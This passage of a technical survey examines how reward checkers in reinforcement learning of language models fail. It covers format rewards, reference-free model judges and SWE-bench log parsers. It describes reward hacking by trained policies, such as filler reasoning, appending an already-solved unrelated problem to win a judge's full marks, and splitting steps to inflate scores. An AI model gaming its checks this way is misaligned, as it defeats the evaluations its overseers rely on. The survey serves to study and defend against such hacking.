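Every policy did worse when trained with the language model alone than with the rule, and the Llama policy ended up worse than it started. Adding TinyV to the rule improved one policy by 0.4 points and hurt the other three. The paper reports better results from correcting the policy's update for the rule's estimated false-negative rate.

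Xu and colleagues report the opposite for their own reader, TinyV. Adding it behind Prime Verifier raised the average over four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, and from 57.2% to 60.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no right response to about half of the questions, while language model judges found none to only 35%, so the reader gave the policy something to learn from on more questions.

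But most of that gain comes from one test, HardVerify-Math, whose 250 questions the researchers chose because Prime Verifier had rejected a right answer to each. On it, Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.0 points from TinyV. On the other three tests, it gained 0.2 points on average, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 1.6. The training questions also favoured TinyV, since the researchers picked 5,000 on which false negatives had occurred. But they scored the three ordinary tests with Prime Verifier. If training with TinyV led the policy to write its answers in more varied forms, those scores would understate the improvement.

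The choice of training questions probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. DeepScaleR has mostly short answers that are easy to compare, so a reader behind the rule has few right answers to recover and many wrong ones to reject. The questions can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues also trained on DeepScaleR and gained 2.3 points. They used a different policy and a different reader model, which reasoned before giving its verdict.

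They also trained a policy with xVerify behind Math-Verify. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement throughout, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7%, compared with 15.3% for Math-Verify alone and 20.4% for Math-Verify with the general reasoning model. This is one run and the AIME is a small test, so the differences in score are weaker evidence than the absence of a collapse.

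Huang and colleagues think xVerify resisted because it gives its verdict at once. A reader that first writes out its reasoning produces text that the policy's answer can steer. They tried deliberately bad answers on 16 readers, and nearly all the readers that write before judging approved some of them. An xVerify model with only 0.5 billion parameters was almost as hard to fool, so size doesn't seem to be the reason. But both xVerify models share their training data, and no experiment separated its effect from that of the short verdict. They did not test TinyV, which also replies with a single word.

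## Rewarding the format itself

A checker's layout rules determine whether it can find the answer, but many developers also reward the layout itself. They may want the policy to keep its reasoning separate from its answer, or to avoid writing things that the checker could misread.

Let $c$ be 1 if a response has the right answer and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 if it is well formed and 0 otherwise. A developer can make the format a condition, so that a response has to be both right and well formed to earn anything:

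$$r = c \cdot f$$

Or the developer can pay a bonus for the format on top of the reward for correctness:

$$r = c + \alpha f$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. *LMM-R1* (2025), a method for training small models that read images and text, uses this formula with an adjustable weight. *DeepSeek-R1* adds the two rewards with equal weight, so $\alpha$ is 1. It gives the bonus for tags around the reasoning. The box around a math answer works more like a condition, because the rule uses the box to find the answer. One checker can therefore use a condition for one part of the layout and a bonus for another.

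### How a small bonus becomes a large one

The size of the format bonus can cancel out in training, because the group-relative advantage divides by the spread of rewards within the group. A small bonus is therefore not necessarily safe, even with $\alpha = 0.2$, where a correct answer is rewarded five times as much as correct formatting.

Suppose a policy gives four wrong responses to a question, and two of them are well formed. The rewards are 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Two wrong and two right responses with no bonus would earn 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives the same advantages. On this question, training pushes the policy towards the layout as hard as it would push it towards the right answer in the second case. A bonus of 0.002 would have the same effect, and only a bonus close to the constant $\epsilon$ in the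 formula would have less.

Under the condition, all four responses earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question.

If a group has sixteen wrong responses and five are well formed, those five each get an advantage of +1.48, whatever the size of the format bonus. If one of the other eleven were right, a bonus of 0.2 would give it +3.59 and the five only +0.31 each. A small bonus therefore has its strongest effect on questions the policy can't answer, which are common for a weak policy. The effect disappears once every response is well formed, because the bonus then raises all rewards equally.

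The next table gives the advantages when a group contains one response of each type.

| Response | Correctness only | Format as a condition | Bonus of 0.2 | Bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | +1.00 | +1.73 | +1.18 | +1.41 |
| Right, badly formed | +1.00 | −0.58 | +0.78 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formed | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formed | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.18 | −1.41 |

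If a correct answer earns 1, a format bonus of 0.2 still gives a correct but badly formatted response most of the available reward. With a bonus of 1, that response earns the same reward as a wrong answer in the right format.

The two bonus columns apply only if the checker can read an answer outside the declared format. If it can't, a correct but badly formatted response earns 0. With a bonus of 0.2, its advantage is −0.70, below the −0.30 of a well-formatted wrong response. A format bonus protects correct answers in the wrong format only if the extraction rule is lenient.

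Every token in a response receives the response's advantage, so the bonus also reinforces the bad arithmetic in a well-formed wrong response. Over many groups this should roughly cancel out, because training discourages the same bad arithmetic in badly formed responses. It won't cancel out if formatting is correlated with reasoning. For example, a policy that answers without reasoning has less text in which to break the format, so the bonus can favor skipping the reasoning.

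### Shortcuts that a strict format can block

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model had to work out who was which, putting its reasoning between one pair of tags and its conclusion between another.

Under the early, looser rules, the policy kept finding shortcuts. Sometimes it skipped the reasoning or put it inside the answer tags. Sometimes it filled the reasoning section by repeating the question or writing "thinking process here". It also guessed repeatedly, went back to thinking after it had answered, and added irrelevant text. The paper also lists correct answers arranged so that the checker couldn't extract them, but these are false negatives rather than shortcuts, since the policy loses reward for them.

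Xie and colleagues tightened the rules in response, requiring each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order, which ruled out a second round of thinking. They also required genuine reasoning, but they enforced the structure with regular expressions, which probably cannot tell reasoning from filler.

Their scores combine a bonus with a condition. A well-formed response gets 1 and a badly formed one −1. The answer adds 2 if it is entirely right, −1.5 if it is wrong, and −2 if it is missing or unreadable. A right answer in the right format therefore totals 3, a wrong answer in the right format −0.5, and a badly formed response with no readable answer −3. Most of the way up from −3 to 3 is correctness, but a policy that solves nothing can still gain 2.5 points by tidying its layout. (They used a different training algorithm, REINFORCE++, so the advantages in the table above don't carry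 over directly.)

The policy's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89% after training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, and Xie and colleagues call the final reward nearly unhackable. But none of the paper's seven research questions compares training with and without the format reward. The result shows that a policy can learn under a strict format, and the list of shortcuts is a good reason to use one, but neither measures how much the format reward helped. The researchers leave open whether a policy free to reason in any layout would do better.

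In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) have stronger evidence, because they saw what happened without the format rules. Their checker is a language model that judges each step of a solution and then the whole, without a reference answer. They multiply its verdict by a format condition that requires one pair of answer tags, one box, and nothing after the answer.

Without this condition, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The checker graded the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. This is a parser differential, because the checker graded whatever came last in the response, while the designer assumed that the response would be an attempt at the question in the prompt. Allowing only one answer, with nothing after it, prevents this mismatch.

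A rule that checks against a reference answer is much less vulnerable to this trick, since the answer to an unrelated problem would match only by coincidence. The strict format mattered so much here partly because the checker had no reference answer.

Rahman and colleagues also rewarded format unintentionally. In one version, 40% of the reward was the share of steps that the checker marked correct, and the policy decided where each step began and ended. Suppose a solution has four steps and one is wrong, so the share is 75%. If the policy splits each of the three correct steps into three, nine steps out of ten are correct and the share is 90%, although the mathematics hasn't changed. Policies learned to break simple operations into many small steps. Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and policies trained with it put the entire solution into a single step.

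The case for penalising bad format is weaker in medical question answering. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two models with about 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They wanted to stop the policies from stating the answer without reasoning and from writing their reasoning outside the thinking tags. The reward for a response is

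$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition gives no value for a right answer in the wrong format, which is the case where treating format as a condition differs most from treating it as a bonus.

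$P_{\text{answer}}$ penalises a thinking block that resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". A small language model converts the block and the phrases into vectors, and the penalty is their similarity if it exceeds a threshold. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the thinking tag.

The table compares each model after ordinary fine-tuning on formatted examples with the same model after training that included the composite reward.

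| Model and test | Format violations, fine-tuned only | Format violations, composite reward | Accuracy, fine-tuned only | Accuracy, composite reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, licensing exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other health questions | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, licensing exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other health questions | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

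The Qwen model broke the format much less often, without losing accuracy. The Llama model had broken the format in only 3% of its exam responses before training. It improved a little on the exam but did worse on both format and accuracy when the questions came from elsewhere. The training set had 1,000 questions and each test had 200. The Qwen model's 40% accuracy had a margin of error of 30 points either way.

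A more basic problem is that Tarek and Beheshti counted violations with the same similarity score and word limit they used for the penalties, so a policy that learned to state its answer early in words unlike the listed phrases would count as improved.

### When the format holds a policy back

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue against rigid format rewards. They trained ten base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Most earlier attempts of this kind used Qwen2.5 models, which follow instructions unusually well even as base models.

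One experiment compared two rewards on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The first gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. The second also gave −1 to any response that didn't follow the required format, for example because its final answer wasn't in a box.

Under the strict reward, the Llama model's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. The Qwen model followed the format from the start but lost accuracy later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues show these results in graphs and give no accuracy figures for the comparison. With the reward for correctness alone, which they used in all their main experiments, the Llama model's average over six math tests rose from 10.6% to 22.0% and the Qwen model's from 40.3% to 55.2%.

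Their explanation is that many base models can't follow the format at first, so the penalty falls on many correct attempts. The advantage formula supports this. If the strict reward still gives 1 to correct well-formed responses and 0 to incorrect ones, a group with one response of each type earns the following.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right, well formed | 1 | +1.51 |
| Right, badly formed | −1 | −0.90 |
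| Wrong, well formed | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong, badly formed | −1 | −0.90 |

Training makes the wrong answer in a box more likely and the right answer without one less likely. The penalty also acts like a bonus for good formatting on questions the policy can't answer. If all the responses are wrong and half are well formed, the rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −1, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. The Llama model started with an average accuracy of 10.6%, so it probably produced many such groups. This fits Zeng and colleagues' description of a model that focused on the format and never learned to answer correctly.

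The experiment tested a penalty, though, which is harsher than requiring the correct layout before rewarding a right answer. Under that requirement, a group in which every response is wrong gets no reward, so training can't teach layout in place of mathematics. Right answers in the wrong layout would still go unrewarded. The comparison doesn't show whether the harm came from teaching layout or from rejecting right answers.

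### Why the results differ

The models differed in how easily they could follow a format when reinforcement learning began. Rahman and colleagues first trained their policy to imitate formatted solutions to 113,000 problems so that its layout would be consistent. Their format condition presumably rejected few responses for layout alone, apart from those that were exploiting the checker. Xie and colleagues recommend putting the opening thinking tag at the end of the prompt, which makes the format much easier for a base model to follow.

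They also chose their model partly for how well it followed the format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an early candidate, kept writing Python code blocks that conflicted with the format, and penalising this didn't fully stop it. They settled on a general Qwen2.5 model, so they succeeded with a model already suited to the format.

Teaching the format by imitation first may also lower a model's final accuracy. Zeng and colleagues had Mistral-Small-24B imitate worked solutions for 100 or 500 steps before reinforcement learning. Both versions started out more accurate than the base model but ended less accurate, and the 500-step version fell further behind. However, the roughly 15,000 solutions were short, so the harm may have come from imitating brief reasoning rather than from the format.

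Format compliance can't explain all of these results, because Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and still declined, while a closely related model did well on the puzzles in *Logic-RL*. The size of the penalty may matter. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, going from a badly formed response to a wrong but well-formed one raised the reward as much as going from wrong to right. In *Logic-RL*, it raised the reward about 70% as much. But the training algorithm and the problems also differed, and no experiment here varied one of these factors alone.

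The type of checker probably explains more of the difference, and both findings can be correct. Zeng and colleagues used a rule that compared answers with a reference, so a loose layout gave the policy few ways to cheat, and strictness mostly reduced the number of right answers. Rahman and colleagues used a language model as the checker, with no reference answer, and a loose layout was disastrous. The evidence against strict formats is better controlled, since Zeng and colleagues ran the same models under both rewards, but it comes from a setting where there was little cheating for strictness to prevent.

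### Rewards that ignore the answer

A small experiment from 2026 tested the effect of rewarding format but not correctness. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight responses per problem, and asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags. The table shows the share of responses in the right format and the accuracy before and after 100 training steps. Accuracy was measured by taking the last number in each response.

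| Reward | In format, before | In format, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format alone | 43.8% | 100% | 22.8% | 2.5% |
| Right number anywhere in the response | 39.0% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 33.5% |
| 0.7 for the right number anywhere, 0.3 for format | 39.0% | 83.8% | 25.8% | 32.5% |
| Right number inside the tags | 41.7% | 89.0% | 26.5% | 28.2% |

The policy rewarded only for format put 96.8% of its responses in the format within 20 steps, but its accuracy had already fallen to 6.0% by then. The researcher argues that once nearly every response earns the same reward, the advantages vanish and nothing protects accuracy. That may explain the later drift down to 2.5%, but most of the loss came earlier, while the policy was still learning the format. The arithmetic probably suffered because the responses that met the format most easily were not the ones with the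 best reasoning, though the results don't include a test of this.

Rewarding correctness alone made the format rarer. The bonus for using the format improved both correctness and use of the format, as one would hope from a bonus paired with a lenient extraction rule.

In the last row, the policy earned the reward only when the right number was inside the tags. Its accuracy by that measure rose from 10% to 27%, but nearly all of the gain came from using the right format more often. Among responses in the right format, the share with the right answer rose from about 24% to about 30%, and accuracy by the last-number measure rose by less than two points. Each result comes from a single run of a very small model evaluated on 50 problems, which is enough to make the collapse in the first row convincing but not to rank the other rows.

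A format reward pushes the policy in a definite direction even though it ignores the answer. With a random reward, where a coin flip decides whether each response earns 1 or 0, every response has an expected advantage of zero, so any improvement has to come from noise or from some other part of the training algorithm.

Researchers have nonetheless disagreed about whether Qwen models improve at mathematics when trained with rewards that carry no information about correctness. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported large gains from such training, and Nikhil Chandak and colleagues answered that faulty evaluations of the untrained models had exaggerated such gains. Lyu's comparison of extractors showed that this can happen when training changes the layout of a model's output more than its answers.

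Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin-flip reward as a control. Average accuracy on three math tests stayed at 29.67%, while a reward based on reference answers raised it to 38%. This is evidence that their gains were real, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the model had already learned a consistent layout from the 113,000 formatted solutions and had little left to gain from layout alone.

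## Reading test results in code checkers

A math checker reads text that the policy wrote, so training can teach the policy to use a layout the checker can read. A code checker runs the policy's program against tests, and much of what it reads comes from a test runner, which runs the tests and prints the results for people to read. If the checker misreads that output, withholding the reward won't help, because training changes the policy, not the test runner.

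### Four signals

A code checker can turn a finished test run into a verdict in four main ways, and in each it reads less than its designer intends.

| Signal | What the designer takes it to mean | What the checker reads |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output | The program works | Whether some characters match a stored string |
| Exit status | The tests ran and none failed | One number, left by the last command |
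| Test log | These particular tests passed | Lines in which a pattern finds a name and a status word |
| Structured report | These particular tests passed | Values stored under certain field names |

Checkers usually judge short exercises by the program's printed output. For example, a checker gives the program the input "3 5" and compares what it prints with the stored output "8". A match shows only that the program handled that input correctly.

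When a program ends, it returns a number called the exit status to the operating system, by convention 0 for success and anything else for failure. A checker can easily read the exit status of the wrong program. Suppose a script runs `pytest | tee log.txt`, where pytest runs a Python project's tests and tee saves a copy of the output. By default, the shell reports the exit status of the last program in the chain, tee, which returns 0 if it saved the file, even if every test failed.

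Checkers need logs or reports when the result of each test matters. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real problem reports in open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and the checker runs the project's tests. Each task lists tests that fail without the fix and must now pass, and tests that already passed and must keep passing. Other tests may fail for unrelated reasons, so one exit status for the whole run isn't enough to tell whether the listed tests passed.

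SWE-bench's *Harness API* documents the checking code. For projects in the Go language, it searches the log for lines that fit this pattern:

`^--- (PASS|FAIL|SKIP): (.+) \((.+)\)$`

The parser reads the line "--- PASS: TestAdd (0.00s)" and records that TestAdd passed. Other testing tools print results differently, and the documentation lists 57 log parsers by name.

Some test runners can also write a structured report in XML or JSON. This makes it clear where a test name ends, but other ambiguities remain. SWE-bench's parsers for two JavaScript projects, PrismJS and Cypress, read JSON with one list of passed tests and one of failed tests. If two tests have the same title and only one passes, the PrismJS parser records a pass because it goes through the passed tests last. The Cypress parser records a failure because it goes through the failed tests last.

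### A test name on two lines

The log of one SWE-bench task, from the web framework Django, contains a result like this:

```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The first line is the test's name, and the second is a programmer's description of it, followed by the result. A person can see that one test passed. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains that SWE-bench's original parser looked for a line ending in "... ok" and took the rest of that line as the test's name. It therefore recorded a pass for "Regression for #9362", a test that doesn't exist.

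This mistake can be harmless. The same parser produced the names in the task's list of required tests, so the wrong name appears there too and the checker finds a match. But if two tests have the same description, the parser stores both results under one name, and the later result replaces the earlier one. If the first test fails and the second passes, only the pass remains.

Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that checks whether the text before "ok" matches the format of a Django test name. If it doesn't, the parser searches backward for the nearest line that does. This handles the example correctly, but it could still pick the wrong name if several tests ran at once and their lines were mixed.

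Parsers can also misclassify status words. SWE-bench's parser for Plotly, a charting library, records a pass if the text after a colon contains "ok" and doesn't contain "failed". It would count "broken" as a pass because the word contains "ok", though Plotly's test runner probably never prints that word there.

### How many verdicts were wrong

Yu and colleagues applied their parser to patches that had passed the tests for two selections of SWE-bench tasks, Lite and Verified. OpenAI had 93 software developers check tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests, and Verified contains 500 that they approved. Yu and colleagues also had a language model write extra tests to find wrong patches that the original tests had missed.

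| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 500 |
| Tasks with errors in the list of required tests | 164 | 271 |
| Wrong patches that passed because of the parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches that the extra tests caught | 170 | 92 |
| Wrong patches found by either method | 176 | 169 |

More than half of the tasks had errors in their lists, but few verdicts changed. The Lite leaderboard implies roughly 3,450 passing patches, so the 64 patches are about 2% of the total. This fits the Django example, where the same misreading occurs on both sides and cancels out.

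If the totals in the last row count each patch once, the extra tests also caught 58 of the 64 patches that the parser fix exposed on Lite, but only 2 of the 79 on Verified. So on Verified, fixing the parser exposed nearly as many wrong patches as writing better tests, and almost none of the same ones. The 64 and the 79 shouldn't be added because the two selections overlap, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out.

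Together, both corrections changed 18 of 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified. The top two systems on Verified went from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

The audit started from patches that had passed, so it could not find correct patches that the old parser had rejected. It also assumes the new parser's reading is correct. The figures are good evidence that log parsing produced false positives, but they don't show how many false negatives there were.

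Even when a checker reads the log correctly, the tests may be inadequate. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* summarises another audit, PatchDiff, of 877 patches that had passed on Verified. Running all the tests written by the projects' developers showed that 68 of the patches were wrong. Generated tests flagged 260 patches that behaved differently from the reference patch, and 215 of these had passed the developers' tests. The researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, which often means the problem report doesn't specify what the program should do.

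### Checking that the tests ran

SWE-bench's current code applies the project's parser to the part of the log between two markers. If the parser finds no results there, the code applies it to the whole log, because some runners print outside the markers. Unlike the fallback rules in math checkers, which apply looser patterns to the same text, this one applies the same patterns to more text.

The code then compares the log with the exit status. If the exit status indicates a problem but the log contains no failed test, the patch doesn't count as a solution. One reason for comparing the two is that programs under test can sometimes influence their own verdicts.

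A missing result is harder to interpret. For most projects, the code counts a required test as failed if it doesn't appear in the log. For six JavaScript projects, it counts the test as passed, because the parsers for those projects record only failures. According to a comment in the code, if the browser that runs the tests fails to launch, no failures are recorded and every required test appears to have passed. The code therefore also looks for a sign that the tests ran, such as a line reading "12 passing".

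A skipped test neither passes nor fails. The code counts it as a failure if the patch was supposed to make it pass, but not if it had passed before. Both choices are reasonable, but neither follows from the skipped status alone.

A run can also fail because of the machine. SWE-bench's code searches failed runs for phrases such as "Cannot allocate memory" and flags them for people to examine, but does not change the score. It labels a missing module as ambiguous, presumably because either the installation or the patch could have caused it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that machine configuration can shift coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models.

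*SWE-Bench++* (2025), a system for generating similar tasks, checks the run before it parses any results. The runner must have started, finished, printed the names of individual tests, and covered the intended ones. A test can fail because of a bug at this stage, but a missing system library means someone has to rebuild the environment.

### One number instead of many parsers

Writing a parser for every project takes a lot of work, so some researchers have language models write them. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) gives a model sample logs and asks for a parser that ignores unrelated lines and uses the last entry when a test appears more than once. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) asks for patterns that match only the summary line at the end of a log and extract the number of tests with each status. This leaves less text to misread, but the counts don't identify the tests, so they stay the same if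 a patch fixes one test and breaks another.

In *SWE-Factory*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the exit status instead of parsers. Their script runs the relevant tests, saves the status, and prints it after a fixed marker, so the checker only has to find that line. The results matched a manual reading of all 2,085 test reports they compared, which came from 12 projects in four programming languages. The comparison left out nine runs that gave no valid exit status, and it covered only the original code and the reference fixes, not the less predictable patches that models write.

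A non-zero exit status can mean that a test failed or that the tests couldn't run. Guo and colleagues used the status to select tasks, keeping those where it was non-zero before the reference fix and 0 afterwards. The method found all 718 suitable tasks, but it also selected 60 where the tests couldn't start before the fix.

In one of the 60, the tests import a function, `to_bool`, that the reference patch creates. If that function is missing, the run stops before the first test. A model that solves the problem but names its function `to_boolean` would therefore fail, although nobody had told it which name to use. Guo and colleagues recommend removing such tasks because they measure whether the model can guess a hidden name.

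### Grading stricter than the task

A checker can read test results correctly and still reject good work. This often happens when tests compare printed output exactly. If the expected output is "3 5 8" and the program prints "3 5 8 " with a space at the end, as simple loops often do, the program fails. An exact comparison with "0.3" also rejects a Python program that adds 0.1 and 0.2, because it prints 0.30000000000000004.

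A designer can fix the first case by splitting both outputs at spaces and line breaks and comparing the pieces. But then a program that prints a two-by-two grid as one row of four numbers also passes, which is wrong if the task is to draw the grid. The second case needs a numeric tolerance, which has the same drawbacks here as it does for math answers.

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce scientific results by running the original code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including grading that penalised the rounded answer "96.12" when the expected value was "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks whose randomness made exact reproduction impossible. After corrections and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which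 a model uses tools), Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

Anthropic doesn't break down the 53-point rise, so it doesn't measure how much strict rounding lowered the score. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the evaluators' announcement, describes the new scaffold as drastically better, especially after they corrected "a few grading errors". The scaffold probably mattered more. Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, have since used the benchmark to study other questions, such as whether agents take shortcuts.

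Anthropic gives two more examples. A task in Terminal-Bench, another coding benchmark, required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. In tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, the instructions told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored the stated goal, and a policy trained on such a checker would learn to ignore the goal too.

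### Fixed formats and free text

The signals differ in how precisely a designer can list what the checker may receive.

| Signal | What it can contain | Who decides how it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Exit status | On Unix systems, a whole number from 0 to 255 | The test runner |
| Structured report | XML or JSON with known field names | The test runner |
| Test log | Any text | The test runner, the project and the program under test |
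| Printed output | Any text, although each test accepts only one or a few forms | The policy, through its program |

An exit status can take fewer forms than any math answer. When it follows a fixed marker, it is as easy to extract as a number after four hash marks, and it has no commas or fractions to normalise. A structured report needs a parser that handles nesting, but standard ones exist, and the designer mainly has to decide what each field means. A test log is most like a math response with no declared format, because the checker has to guess which words matter. Printed output is the code signal most like a boxed answer, because the policy determines what it contains.

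Gupta and Joshi conclude that rule-based math checkers mostly reject right answers, whereas tests mostly accept wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. The original tests tried too few inputs, which is enough to explain the drop without parsing errors. Tests written by language models can also reject correct programs. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests that models wrote were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

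## What training does with a checker's errors

Loosening a checker makes it accept some right answers it used to reject, but also some wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how each kind of error affects the policy over hundreds of updates. Random errors are the simplest case because a short formula describes their effect.

### Random errors

Let $a$ be the false-positive rate and $b$ the false-negative rate. Suppose every wrong response has the same chance $a$ of earning a reward, and every right one the same chance $b$ of missing it. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong response then earns $a$ on average and a right one earns $1-b$, and one line covers both cases:

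$$E[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^*$$

Every response gets the constant $a$, so it disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that rewards right and wrong responses at the same rate, and negative for one that rewards wrong responses at a higher rate.

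Suppose a strict checker has a false positive rate of $a = 0$ and a false negative rate of $b = 0.15$, and a lenient one has $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.02$. Then $J$ is 0.85 for the strict checker and 0.93 for the lenient one. The lenient checker has a higher $J$ because it removes 13 percentage points of false negatives and adds only 5 of false positives, and $J$ weights both equally.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how $J$ affects a whole training run, assuming an idealised policy with very large groups and very small updates. If $J$ is positive, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. So as long as $J$ is positive, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that a checker with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many updates as a perfect one. The policy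 must sometimes give a right answer, or training has nothing to reinforce.

Group-relative advantages complicate the choice between the two checkers because the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage is $J/\sigma$ higher for right responses than for wrong ones. This gap varies with how often the policy is right, because $\sigma$ depends on it.

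| Share of responses that are right | Strict checker | Lenient checker | Perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.05 | 2.66 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1.72 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 2.94 | 3.33 |

The two checkers give equally strong signals when the policy is right about 26% of the time. Below that, the strict checker's signal is stronger despite its lower $J$. When only 10% of responses are right, nearly a third of the lenient checker's rewards go to wrong responses. When 90% are right, the strict checker does more damage, because most of the responses it rejects are right and each gets a large negative advantage. In the theory, the share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ after $t$ updates if there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if there are some.

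The division by $\sigma$ may explain an experimental result that $J$ alone does not. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and flipped rewards at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, at $J = 0.3$ the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with clean rewards. If one checker's false-positive rate is the other's false-negative rate and vice versa, the formula predicts faster learning with the checker that has more false negatives, as long as the policy is right less than half the time, as this one was. Neither noisy run reached the clean score, so slower learning still lowers accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

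Policies can tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite Lv and colleagues (2025), who flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that a policy can learn

An error rate stays constant only if the policy can't influence it. Suppose the strict checker's false negatives all come from one layout. Responses in that layout earn no reward, so training makes them rarer, $b$ falls towards 0, and $J$ rises towards 1. Suppose the lenient checker's false positives all come from a feature that the policy can add to any response. Training makes that feature more common, and once every response has it, all responses earn the reward, right or wrong, so $a$ is 1, $b$ is 0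 and $J$ is 0. At that point the lenient checker, which looked better at the start, no longer provides a training signal.

Egashira and colleagues tested this with long sums of decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these sums perfectly, so the researchers could add errors to a perfect checker and still track the true reward at every step. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new sums per step. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on 500 further sums.

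| Checker during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers if the response contains `\[` | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers if it does not contain `\[` | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Also accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
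| Also accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The mark `\[` opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, and both models often used it. When the checker rejected responses that contained it, the policies learned to leave it out and then improved almost as much as with the perfect checker, though with a delay.

When the checker accepted any answer within 10% of the correct sum, its false-positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50, because getting that close is much easier than getting the sum exactly right. Almost every response then earned the reward, so the advantages vanished and the policies stopped improving.

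Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by keeping only the near misses above the right answer, or only those below it. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the policy did worse than with the full range, especially for OLMo, probably because it learned to overestimate or underestimate.

A tolerance much tighter than ten percent can also do harm. When the researchers started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy still plateaued at the common relative tolerance of 0.0001 and collapsed at larger ones. If the right sum is 1043.9201, a checker with a tolerance of 0.0001 accepts 1044, so the policy never has to get the decimals right. Such errors are much less likely to pass when the answers are short whole numbers.

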